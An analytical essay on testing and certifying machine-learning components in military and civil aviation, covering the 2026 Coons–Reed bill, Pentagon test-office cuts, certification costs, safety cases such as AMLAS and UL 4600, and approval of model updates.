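In June 2026, US Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. It would put much of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons into law, so that the waiver board could not waive it, and extend it to other military AI. The under secretary for research and engineering would have to verify a system before prototyping or formal development, and again before troops received it. Each verification would be valid for three years.

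The bill's most important testing clause makes the Pentagon test office responsible for realistic testing "regardless of the acquisition pathway". That would close the fast-track gap in law, but the bill provides no extra staff for the work, and the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

Two other provisions could weaken the testing clause. First, a "substantially similar variant" of a verified system would also count as verified. That is sensible for a missile with a new battery, but a retrained network may look like a similar variant on paper and still make different mistakes, although a separate clause does require tests of later changes. Second, the bill exempts several kinds of system from its general policy, including supervised defences against incoming attacks. The testing clause applies only to systems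 covered by that policy, so it would not apply to the exempt ones. The defence secretary could also exempt a weapon that nobody continuously monitors, after finding it safer than supervised alternatives and giving Congress's defence committees 30 days to object.

The Senate Armed Services Committee adopted much of this text in its draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would also require records of how a weapon selected its targets, and a central store of data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Testers could use this data to find weaknesses that appear too rarely in any single programme for its staff to recognise them.

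The same draft would set up a command for robotic systems. According to PolicyRisk, its commander would become the main operational test authority for these systems and could buy some prototypes. The command would also train forces and write doctrine for using them. One organisation would then both test the systems and have an interest in their success, which is the conflict Congress tried to remove in 1983.

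None of this was law by 8 December 2026. On that day the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on its own draft and the bill that the House had passed in July. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers had published separate versions. The House version, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has sections on the test office's deputy directors, the availability of its annual reports, and a shared store of test data. All three respond to complaints made after the cuts. The bill's part on research and testing has no section on reviewing autonomous weapons, but the Coons and Reed text would amend acquisition law, so a version of it could appear in another part.

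### Too few people who understand the networks

An independent tester who doesn't understand machine learning has to rely on the developer's explanations. The Pentagon test office issued its manual on testing AI in December 2024. The reorganisation that began less than six months later abolished the directorate that handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. GAO's list of the office's current units includes one for cyber security but none for AI. The remaining staff told GAO about gaps in electronic warfare, a much older specialty, so the office probably has no machine-learning experts to spare.

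Civil regulators have had to learn from the companies they regulate. The FAA and EASA both studied runway guidance with Daedalean, and Collins Aerospace's altitude adviser gave the FAA a chance to work out what evidence to ask for. This is probably the quickest way to learn, but it means the first applicants help shape the standard of proof. Regulators need some experts of their own to notice when that standard suits the applicant too well.

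### Access to reports, data and models

On 30 July 2026, the Pentagon test office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that congressional leaders were demanding an explanation. The Pentagon called the removal a proactive security measure. That explanation is hard to believe, because POGO found that anyone who knew the files' addresses could still open many of them in mid-August. POGO also pointed out that the law requires an unclassified version of the annual report and requires the Pentagon to post such reports publicly.

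Some secrecy is necessary, for example about any paint pattern that hides a tank from the Army's missile. But the office could still publish, as it did for decades, how many tests a weapon had completed, whether ordinary troops had operated it and whether it was effective overall. Without those reports, outsiders can't tell whether a weapon passed a demanding test or never had one.

Secrecy can also hamper the testers. The reorganisation reduced their access to the secure rooms where they read classified material. It also stopped the work of the Institute for Defense Analyses, the contractor that manages the Pentagon's raw test data, so the office's staff lost access to that data for about two months.

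Suppliers control another part of the evidence, and the kind of access testers have to a learned component determines which tests they can run. In 2025, GAO recommended giving testers the contractor's digital models of a weapon early in its development, but the Pentagon's policies for most major spending don't require this. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, and Warren and Norcross wrote that it had carried out none of them by August 2026.

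| What the supplier provides | What testers can do with it |
|---|---|
| The working system only | Count failures on their own test cases |
| The training data | Look for missing conditions and for test cases that the network has already seen |
| The weights | Calculate the most damaging attacks and attempt proofs |
| Notice of every update | Know which version their results describe |

A supplier may reasonably refuse to hand over weights that were expensive to train, but testers could examine them on its premises. The buyer has to write this right of access into the contract, because its bargaining power falls sharply once troops depend on the product. The Coons and Reed bill contains no right of access to a supplier's training data or weights.

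### Standards by consensus

Civil regulators leave much of the technical detail to industry committees, which work slowly. The committee that turned DO-178B into DO-178C took almost seven years. If ED-324 is published on its latest target date, it will appear five years and eight months after the Statement of Concerns that called for it.

The delay gives engineers from many companies time to look for flaws in the text, after which regulators on both sides of the Atlantic can accept the same evidence. But most of those engineers work for companies that will have to comply, so the committee has little reason to write a rule that those companies can't yet meet.

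A single office can issue rules faster, as the Pentagon test office did with its manual on AI. But rules that rest on one office's authority are also easier to remove, and the January 2026 strategy created a board that can waive them.

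## What testing costs and who pays

Officials who shorten or waive tests usually want to save time and money. The potential savings are hard to estimate because manufacturers rarely disclose their certification costs, and many published figures come from companies that sell tools or advice.

### Aircraft software

An older study published by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, gives ranges based on industry experience with DO-178B for how many lines of code an engineer completes in a day. The last column of the table assumes 220 working days a year.

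| Assurance level | Lines per day | Person-years for 10,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3–12 | 3.8–15 |
| B | 8–20 | 2.3–5.7 |
| C | 15–40 | 1.1–3.0 |
| D | 25–64 | 0.7–1.8 |

On these figures, level A code takes five to eight times as much work as level D code. The engineering firm Solcept gives 125 to 500 hours per thousand lines for levels C and D and 400 to 2,500 for A and B. With an eight-hour day, the Eurocontrol ranges are 125 to 533 and 400 to 2,667 hours. These are so close to Solcept's that both sets probably come from the same data, in which case Solcept's figures are not independent confirmation.

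In *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits*, Hilderman estimates much smaller cost differences between levels, based on his consulting projects. He estimates that level D costs only 15 per cent more than medium-quality commercial software, level C 35 per cent more than level D, and level A barely more than level B. The cost rises most from D to C, as does the number of objectives, which goes from 26 to 62 according to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025). If Hilderman is right, level A probably costs less than twice as much as level D.

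Hilderman sells training in the standard and has a reason to make it look affordable, while Synopsys sells code-checking tools and has a reason to make it look expensive. Synopsys puts certification at $25 to $100 per line and says that close scrutiny of the most critical code can double the cost. Some of the disagreement may be real, though. Level A programs tend to do harder jobs, so lines per day partly reflects the difficulty of the program rather than the rigour of the standard.

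All of these figures fit a learned component badly, because most of the work goes into its data. If a checker who costs $50 an hour spends ten seconds on each of a million runway images, the labels cost about $140,000. Photographing new places costs more. If a flight to one more airport costs $10,000 (also an invented figure), the 130 test airports in the earlier example cost $1.3 million. To lower the limit the tests support from 2.3 per cent of airports to 0.1 per cent, testers would need about 3,000 airports and $30 million.

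### Military tests and ranges

*Test and Evaluation Trends and Costs for Aircraft and Guided Weapons* (Fox, Boito and colleagues, 2004) found that testing took about 21 per cent of development costs for US military aircraft and 15 per cent for guided weapons. These figures cover only what programme offices typically pay to test complete systems, so they exclude tests of individual parts.

Operational testing is a small part of a defence programme's acquisition cost. *The Marginal Cost to Programs of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2011), a briefing by the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, gives an average of 0.65 per cent across 76 programmes, with only seven above 1.5 per cent. DOT&E and the service agencies that reviewed these costs had an interest in making tests look cheap. However, *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), by the government's auditors at GAO, concluded that DOT&E's oversight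 had caused only limited increases in cost and schedule.

Testing's share of a programme's cost depends heavily on whether it is measured against the lifetime cost or the development budget. *How much testing is enough?* (Mortlock, 2018) gives official estimates for two Army programmes. Testing the Joint Common Missile would have cost $293 million, which was 4 per cent of its lifetime cost but 30 per cent of its development budget. Testing the Ground Combat Vehicle would have cost $417 million, which was 0.5 per cent of its lifetime cost and 5 per cent of its development budget. Testing was thus eight times as large a share of lifetime cost for the missile as for the vehicle, although the missile's tests would have cost less. The missile's share was higher partly because testers destroy most of the missiles they fire and a missile in storage costs little to maintain. The services also have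 no standard way of accounting for test costs, according to the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA).

Programme figures leave out part of the cost of test ranges. The National Academies put the funding of the 23 major US ranges at about $4 billion. Congress pays a significant part of this directly, and the law stops the ranges from charging most customers for overheads, so a test looks cheaper to a programme manager than it is. But the manager often has to pay for anything specific to one test, such as a new kind of target, and the National Academies found no stable process for setting money aside for later operational tests. Most test spending also comes late in development, and Fox and colleagues found that managers are then under pressure to recover earlier overruns.

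### A fixed cost spread over a fleet

Much of the cost of approval is the same whether a manufacturer sells ten units or ten thousand. Let $F$ be the cost of the first approval, $r$ the share of it that the developer pays again for each update, $K$ the number of updates, and $N$ the number of units sold. The approval cost per unit is

$$c = \frac{F(1 + rK)}{N}$$

Suppose a first approval costs $10 million at level A, Synopsys's upper figure for 100,000 lines of code, and $1.5 million at level D. Suppose also that each update costs 30 per cent of the first approval cost and that the product stays in service for 20 years. The developer makes either four updates in that time or 240, one a month.

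| Level and fleet | Cost per aircraft, 4 updates | Cost per aircraft, 240 updates |
|---|---|---|
| A, 5,000 aircraft | $4,400 | $146,000 |
| A, 50 aircraft | $440,000 | $14.6 million |
| D, 5,000 aircraft | $660 | $21,900 |
| D, 50 aircraft | $66,000 | $2.2 million |

The most expensive case costs about 22,000 times as much per aircraft as the cheapest. Developers therefore have a financial reason, as well as a safety one, to start with advisory functions on common aircraft and change them rarely. The military figures fit this pattern, since DOT&E found that operational testing was relatively expensive mainly because the total programme cost was low. *A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process Based on DO-178C/DO-331* (2020) notes that DO-178C adds significant cost and time, and reports that makers of small aircraft and drones have been working with authorities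 on alternatives.

Learned components probably cost more to update than the table suggests. Engineers can often retest only the affected parts of ordinary code, but they can't do this with a retrained network, so the cost of each update is closer to that of the first approval unless the authority has agreed on a cheaper way to approve updates. If each update costs as much as the first approval, monthly updates cost the large level A fleet $482,000 per aircraft instead of $146,000.

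The fixed cost of approval also discourages useful updates. If an update costs $3 million to approve and is worth $1,000 to the operator of each aircraft, a manufacturer with fewer than 3,000 aircraft in service would lose money on it. An authority can order a manufacturer to fix a known danger, but it won't do so for every small weakness.

### Why developers test too little

A developer pays for its tests, but passengers and bystanders get most of the benefit. Suppose another $10 million of testing would make a crash one percentage point less likely. The crash would do $2 billion of harm, of which the developer would bear $500 million in compensation and lost sales. The tests are worth $20 million to society but only $5 million to the developer, so it has no financial reason to run them.

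Liability narrows this gap by making the manufacturer pay for more of the harm. It works less well for a start-up, which may go bankrupt before paying everyone. US military contractors can often defeat a lawsuit by showing that their product met reasonably precise specifications approved by the government and that they disclosed the dangers they knew of. With a learned component, the victim may have to work out whether the fault lay with the data, the network, the code around it or the operator. After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the safety operator but not the company, which settled with Elaine Herzberg's family.

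Customers can't easily reward the safer product because they rarely see the difference. An airline with 20 aircraft flies about 600,000 hours in ten years. If a landing system fails dangerously once in ten million hours, the airline has a 94 per cent chance of seeing no failure in that time. If the system fails ten times as often, the chance is still 55 per cent. An airline that can't tell the two systems apart has little reason to pay more for the better one, but certification at least sets a minimum safety standard for both.

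The first company to seek approval for a new kind of component also has to pay to help the authority work out what evidence to accept. Suppose this costs $5 million, an ordinary application costs another $5 million, and the approved product earns $8 million before these costs. The first applicant loses $2 million, while each later one makes $3 million, so every company would prefer to wait for a rival to go first. A patent or a head start in the market can outweigh the loss. Governments can also pay for some of the research that applicants can share, as the European Union did with MLEAP.

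### Faults found late

Skipping a test saves money only if the test would have found nothing. According to a summary of a study by Lo, Balaban and colleagues, testers judged 36 of 136 US military systems operationally unsuitable between 1984 and 2006, for example because they broke down too often.

A fault found after production has started costs more to fix because the units already built must also be corrected. According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2022), the Pentagon was buying up to 152 F-35 fighters a year before it had finished their operational tests, and was on course to own a third of the planned fleet before deciding on full-rate production. If a fault costs $2 million per aircraft to correct (an invented figure), each year of production at the peak rate before the fault is found adds about $300 million.

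Full-rate production of the F-35 was more than ten years late by 2022, which GAO attributed largely to problems in developing a simulator for key tests. Pilots later completed the 64 simulated missions (Aviation Week, *F-35 Program Finishes Long-Delayed Simulated Mission Trials*). The F-35 seems to be unusual. DOT&E (2011) examined 41 programmes and found that test problems had contributed to delays in six, but were never the main cause. However, DOT&E chose the programmes itself.

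Grounding an airliner costs even more. In January 2020, Boeing estimated that the 737 MAX grounding would cost about $18.6 billion, or $48 million for each of the 387 aircraft in service when it began. A few more simulator sessions that started with a broken sensor would have cost almost nothing by comparison.

More testing isn't always worth the money. Mortlock managed the Army's choice of a new camouflage pattern, which took six years and $10 million of tests. He says senior leaders kept demanding more field trials because they didn't trust the statistically stronger results from controlled tests.

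### When waiting costs lives

If a new system is safer than the one it replaces, every month that testing delays it leads to injuries it would have prevented. Waymo's comparison with human drivers implies that its cars avoid about 0.2 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. At 4 million miles a week, keeping the whole service off the road for three months would lead to about ten more such crashes, if the benchmark is fair and people drove the same miles themselves.

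Before a test, however, nobody knows that the new system is safer. Suppose that releasing it now, rather than after a three-month test, has a 90 per cent chance of preventing ten serious crashes and a 10 per cent chance of exposing a flaw that would cause 50 extra crashes before anyone withdrew the system. If the test would certainly catch the flaw, waiting would, on average, avoid five crashes and allow nine that the system would have prevented. If the flaw would cause 150 crashes instead, waiting would avoid 15 on average and be the better choice. The decision depends at least as much on how bad a failure could become, and how quickly the operator could stop it, as on the average outcome.

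Airliners are already so safe that a better landing aid would prevent few deaths in a year, while one bad approach could kill hundreds of people. Regulators can therefore take their time with a new landing aid. They have less reason to take their time with the F-16's automatic ground-collision system, which has saved roughly one pilot a year.

### Proofs written by AI

Evidence is most likely to become cheaper for conventional code. The seL4 kernel, the core of a small operating system, has 8,700 lines of C. Verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is about two lines of code per working day, slower than the bottom of the level A range.

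In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem reported that the AI model Claude had proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

The researchers started from existing tests that feed unusual inputs to a library and look for crashes. They turned each test into a mathematical statement that the program exits normally, with no memory error or failed assertion, for every input under 64 megabytes. Claude then wrote the proofs, and a separate program, the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq, checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks, and that the proofs cover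 239 entry points, not whole libraries, and assume a single-threaded program on a modelled RISC-V processor.

The comparison with seL4 makes the newer work look better than it is, because the seL4 proofs show that the kernel meets its specification, which is a much stronger property than not crashing. Still, cutting the labour from decades to weeks is enough to change what developers can afford. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that an AI model's mistakes do little harm here, since the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again.

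Cheaper proofs would also help with updates and new hardware. Proofcraft (2026) completed the seL4 security proofs for one family of processors in August 2026, two years after proving that the code matched its specification on those processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes an AI-assisted proof that covers a complete program on x86 processors, which are common in ordinary computers.

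A valid proof can establish the wrong property. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become cheaper, the hard part is choosing the specification and the model of the system. Their company sells verification, but the runway network supports their argument. A program that returns the same four corners for every image never crashes or misuses memory, so the kind of proof that Claude wrote for the libraries would hold for it. An AI model could also prove that the onboard code performs the network's arithmetic exactly, but it couldn't prove that the network finds the runway unless somebody first wrote down which images contain one.

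Suppose a system costs $10 million to approve, with $8 million going to its conventional code and $2 million to its network. If AI cuts the cost of approving the code by 90 per cent, the total falls to $2.8 million, and the network accounts for 71 per cent of it. If the code and the network had each cost $5 million, the same cut would reduce the total only to $5.5 million.

Developers could gain more by applying the cheap proofs to a runtime guard, because they would pay for the proof only once, no matter how often they retrained the network.

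## What a comparable regime for learned components would require

Even if each piece of evidence becomes easier to produce, somebody still has to combine test results, development records, proofs and trials into a single decision about a particular aircraft. In a safety case, the developer explains how each piece supports the claim that the system is safe enough, so that a reviewer can look for the weakest step in the argument.

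### A safety case for the runway network

In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York set out their method for building this argument around a learned component. It has six stages: define the component's role in the system, set its safety requirements, collect the data, train the model, verify it and deploy it. Each stage has a template for splitting a claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) uses the method to build a case for a network that detects pedestrians for emergency braking, and reports that the method yields 34 items of evidence.

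Suppose an airline wants to use the runway network in clear daylight at 100 listed airports. A guard compares the camera-based position with satellite navigation and orders a climb if they disagree. The pilots can see the runway, so safety engineers rate an undetected wrong position as "major" and apply the limit of one in 100,000 to each landing. The top claim is then that the system gives a dangerously wrong position without warning in no more than one in 100,000 clear-daylight landings at these airports.

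| Claim beneath it | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The corner tolerance keeps the position error safe | Simulated landings with every corner wrong by the full tolerance | The real camera may be worse than the simulated one |
| The data cover the domain | Records of airports, seasons, sun angles and label checks | A condition that nobody listed may matter |
| The developers trained and chose the network properly | Log of training runs and internal tests | A careful team can still produce a bad network |
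| The network is dangerously wrong in at most 1 landing in 1,000 | 3,000 varied landings without such an error, on data the developers never saw | Landings at one airport resemble one another |
| The guard misses at most 1 error in 100 | 300 realistic errors, all caught; proof of the switching logic | Errors that testers invent may be easier to catch than real ones |
| The installed system behaves like the tested one | Matching outputs on the onboard computer; flight trials | Lenses get dirty and cameras shift |
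| The system switches off outside its domain | Tests at dusk, in haze and at unlisted airports | Haze has no sharp boundary |

The figures for the network and the guard combine to give the top claim:

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

Testers would have 95 per cent confidence in each figure, and therefore at least 90 per cent in the product of the two, provided the 300 errors resemble those the network makes. Listing the airports also helps because testers can try every one about 30 times, whereas a sample of 130 airports would support only a weak claim about an airport outside it. They would need to repeat some of those tests after an airport resurfaced its runway.

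AMLAS starts from safety requirements that system engineers supply, and its top claim depends on the stated assumption that they are correct. If the engineers supplied the three-pixel tolerance, a team could complete every stage and still produce a dangerous system. If they supplied a position accuracy in metres, the team would have to convert it to pixels and validate the conversion. Hawkins and colleagues suggest simulating a system that meets the component's requirements and observing the outcome, which would expose the three-pixel mistake.

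Under this method, a separate team also collects verification data that could make the network fail, and keeps the data from the developers. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues add in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025) that these data need not be balanced or complete, because they should concentrate on realistic but difficult cases. A score on such a set doesn't estimate the failure rate in operation, so the 3,000 landings have to be a separate, representative sample.

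Labelling the data needs as much care as selecting it. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for retinal scans whose measured errors fell by 30 per cent when three specialists resolved their disagreements over the labels instead of taking a majority vote. They also cite a model for predicting kidney failure for which 93.6 per cent of the training data came from men.

Teams have applied AMLAS to wildfire alerts and sepsis treatment as well as pedestrian braking. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to components that learn by trial and error. But Paterson and colleagues say some basic questions remain open, including how to define precise performance requirements and how to justify the choice of data on safety grounds.

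### What UL 4600 adds

AMLAS covers only the component. UL 4600, which the American standards body Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, covers a complete autonomous product, including its maintenance and supply chain. It requires a safety case and includes long lists of prompts about things developers might forget. UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) based those prompts on light road vehicles, and UL Standards & Engagement's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023) reports that the third edition added trucks. The runway team would have to write many of its own prompts, such as one about what happens if an airport repaints its threshold.

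UL 4600 doesn't define a pass mark for safety, according to The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard*. An independent assessor must review the safety case, but *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors, explains that the assessor may work for the developer. The assessor mainly checks whether the case is complete and traceable, and the developer doesn't have to show it to outsiders. The scope statement, reproduced by GlobalSpec, describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. A regulator relying on conformance alone would know that the argument had no obvious gaps, but not whether it was sound.

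### How a reviewer attacks the argument

Safety engineers use the word "defeater" for a reason why a claim in a safety case might be false. A reviewer of the runway case could challenge the evidence, for example by finding that some labels mark the paved shoulder instead of the runway edge. She could accept the evidence but argue that it doesn't establish the claim, because all 3,000 landings took place in summer. Or she could challenge the claim directly by finding a landing in which the network was wrong and the guard gave no warning.

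She should also ask how often pilots will use the system outside its domain. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) warns that leaving this out, or ignoring poor test data, can lead developers to overestimate safety. Suppose one landing in 100 takes place in haze or dusk that the system fails to recognise. If the network is wrong in a tenth of those landings and the guard still misses one error in 100, they add

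$$0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 10^{-5}$$

to the risk per landing. That almost doubles the total, so the top claim fails even though every test result stands.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and interpret doubtful results in its favour. Haddon-Cave had found much the same problem in the Nimrod safety case.

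Leveson's remedy was for engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe. Haddon-Cave wanted shorter documents that concentrated on the main risks, and proposed calling them "risk cases". *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* provides templates for recording defeaters and describes two workshops at which British defence staff and foreign experts reviewed its arguments. These can help, but a team may record only the objections it can answer. An authority could check for this by planting flaws in a practice case. If reviewers found 12 of 20 planted flaws, it would be optimistic to assume they had found nearly all the flaws in the real case.

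### The institutions behind the argument

Reviewers can't examine every use of machine learning this closely, so a regime needs approval tiers. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) proposes three tiers for the US military.

| Tier | Examples | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots, document summaries | Automated checks within 72 hours |
| 2 | Intelligence analysis, logistics, predictive maintenance | A 15-day review that builds on another service's approval |
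| 3 | Autonomous weapons, targeting, combat systems | A full assurance case and joint approval |

Matching the effort to the risk is sensible, but these examples sort systems by purpose. An intelligence aid that puts a school on a target list could kill as many people as a faulty targeting program, yet it would get the 15-day review. Civil aviation avoids this by basing the assurance level on the worst effect of a failure.

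Besides holding protected test data, reviewers need access to the model and the records of its training. Courtney proposes a standard file that accompanies each model and lists its design, data, training history, borrowed components, software, security tests and licence terms. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington research institute CNAS, recommends writing disclosure duties into contracts so that suppliers can't deliver "hidden AI" that testers don't know about.

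Once the system is in use, operators have to watch for changes. According to Valentin and colleagues, under EASA's guidance they would monitor the model's input, its output and its internal representation of the scene. For the runway network, the simplest measure would be the number of warnings from the guard. If 100 aircraft each make four landings a day, and the network is wrong once in 1,000 landings, the fleet should get about three warnings a week. If the error rate rose tenfold, the fleet would get about eight in two days. The chance of an undetected error in those two days would be about 8 per cent, so the operator would probably notice the problem before it did any harm.

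Counting warnings won't reveal a hazard that nobody anticipated. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer. During deployment, it sometimes gave the right diagnosis but marked too little of the diseased tissue, and the team had to reopen its original hazard analysis.

The new international rules for driverless cars include much of this. A United Nations forum adopted them on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must write a safety case and show that the car is at least as safe as a competent human driver. They must also run an audited safety management system, record driving data, and monitor and report on the cars in use (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous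 Vehicles* (2026) that the draft set no numerical performance requirements, so authorities will have to judge what counts as an unreasonable risk.

The regulation on approving such vehicles can't count as adopted before the end of January 2027, because governments have six months from 30 July to object to it (United Nations, 2026). UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month.

American manufacturers certify their own cars. The SELF DRIVE bill, which a House panel advanced in February according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026), would require them to write a safety case and make it available to regulators. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected that the draft didn't require manufacturers to submit it routinely, Smart Cities Dive reported. Without routine submission, regulators might first see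 a safety case after a crash, too late to use it to prevent that crash.

Finally, the authority must be able to withdraw its approval. California suspended the driverless permits of the robotaxi company Cruise in October 2023, three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after its analysts had forecast more crashes. The decision would be easier if the approval stated when use must stop. For example, a limit of eight guard warnings in a week would take a properly working runway system out of use by chance only about once in eight years.

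### Approving updates

Under normal rules, a medical device manufacturer may need a new approval each time it retrains a network. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers an alternative in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The manufacturer describes future changes in its first application, and the FDA authorises them in advance, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains.

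*FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* (Vecchione) lists three parts of a predetermined change control plan: the intended changes, the method for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their effects. Changes outside the plan can still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The FDA's guidance isn't legally binding.

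A plan for the runway network might let developers retrain it on new images from the 100 listed airports. It would not let them add night landings, change the camera or use a different kind of network. It would also fix the test method and the pass mark. If each version only had to make no more than 5 per cent more errors than the previous one, 20 updates could raise the error rate by a factor of

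$$1.05^{20} \approx 2.7$$

The pass mark should therefore stay at the level in the original approval.

Each version also needs fresh test data. The fleet of 100 aircraft could record 3,000 landings in about eight days of clear weather. Testers could keep these recordings from the developers and run the new version on them.

Some of the other evidence survives retraining.

| Evidence | Status after retraining |
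|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and requirements | Valid if the task and domain stay the same |
| Proof of the guard's switching logic | Valid |
| Tests of how many errors the guard catches | Uncertain, because the new version may make different errors |
| Checks of the old training data | Valid for those images only |
| Checks of the onboard program | Valid if developers store the weights separately |
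| Test scores and proofs about the network | Void until engineers repeat them |
| Trials with pilots | Partly valid, if the system's behaviour looks the same to them |
| Service record | Useful as prior evidence, but not as a record of the new version |

The guard's test results are easy to overlook. Suppose the old network usually failed by placing the runway far to one side, which the guard always caught. A new version might make half as many errors, but those errors might place the runway only slightly too near, within the guard's tolerance. The network's score would improve while the landing system became more dangerous.

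### Four positions

EASA and the committee writing ED-324 would add objectives for data and training to the present rules. Manufacturers and regulators already know the process, and authorities on both sides of the Atlantic could accept the same file. The objection is that nobody has shown how well meeting these objectives predicts safety in service, and there is no accepted method yet for meeting some of them.

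Others would confine learned components to minor functions, or put a guard around them. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) summarises Bloomfield and Rushby's argument that if developers can offer only weak assurance for a component, the rest of the system should compensate, for example with a strongly assured guard. This is the safest of the four positions, and engineers can apply it now. But it would rule out some of the most valuable uses, such as landing in fog when satellite navigation fails.

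In its January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon favours fielding early and learning from use, on the grounds, as quoted by Courtney, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Real use does expose faults that testers never imagined, and delay can cost lives when the existing system is worse. But somebody has to bear the failures from which everyone else learns. If an operator withdraws a system after its third serious failure, a cruising-altitude adviser will have wasted some fuel, but an automatic landing system could have destroyed three airliners. Early fielding also teaches very little if nobody records the failures or has the power to stop the system's use.

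Requiring a full safety case for each use fits the evidence best, because a component is safe only for a particular job in particular conditions. A safety case also requires the developer to state assumptions that a checklist might miss. However, safety cases take considerable work, and few reviewers understand both machine learning and the system around it. If these reviewers had to approve hundreds of minor uses, they would have less time for the dangerous ones, and developers would learn to fill in templates.

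A tiered regime can use each of the four positions. Operators could field an altitude adviser early, with monitoring and a set limit at which they would withdraw it. Added objectives would suit functions whose failure is no worse than major. Above that level, the developer should have to provide both a full safety case and a conventional guard. If a failure would be catastrophic and no guard is possible, the authority should refuse approval, because none of the four positions supplies enough evidence.

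### General-purpose models

A runway network has one task, so engineers can assess what happens when it fails. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can both summarise a maintenance log and suggest targets, so it has no fixed task from which to derive hazards, requirements or an operational domain. Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS is mainly for more traditional models, and Manual 5000.101 excludes generative AI altogether.

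The authority can still approve a particular use. Tan divides the structural analysis of an aircraft wing spar into 17 pieces of work and decides what part AI may play in each. A model wrote the program that defines the spar's shape, and engineers would use it only if it passed 23 fixed checks, which it did on the first attempt. Conventional software calculated the stresses. Where those results lacked the evidence needed for a pass, an engineer had to decide, even though the numbers looked good. Tan doesn't claim to have shown that the spar is safe, but the method lets a reviewer judge the checks without trusting the model.

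Checking with a second model is a weaker safeguard. Tan cites research on more than 350 language models that found that their errors were substantially correlated, even between large models from different companies.

An approval is short-lived if the model is replaced often. Courtney reports that permission to run software on US military networks usually takes three to six months, while the January strategy sets a goal of deploying new models within 30 days. He recommends updating the assurance case for every fielded system once a year. If a supplier released a model every two months, that case would describe only one version in six. Those who use models for dangerous functions may have to keep an approved version for longer, which requires a contract that stops the supplier from changing or withdrawing it.

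Suppliers also keep their weights and training data secret, and Courtney notes that commercial licences can restrict a model to particular programmes or users. One way to give outside assessors access is to embed them with the supplier, as was done at AI laboratories in late 2026.

Embedded assessors could answer questions that a certifier can't investigate from outside, such as whether a supplier trained its model on the protected test cases or changed it after approval. If a certifier relied on their access, the law or the purchase contract would have to guarantee it so that the supplier couldn't withdraw it. Somebody would still have to test the model in the cockpit or headquarters where people will use it.
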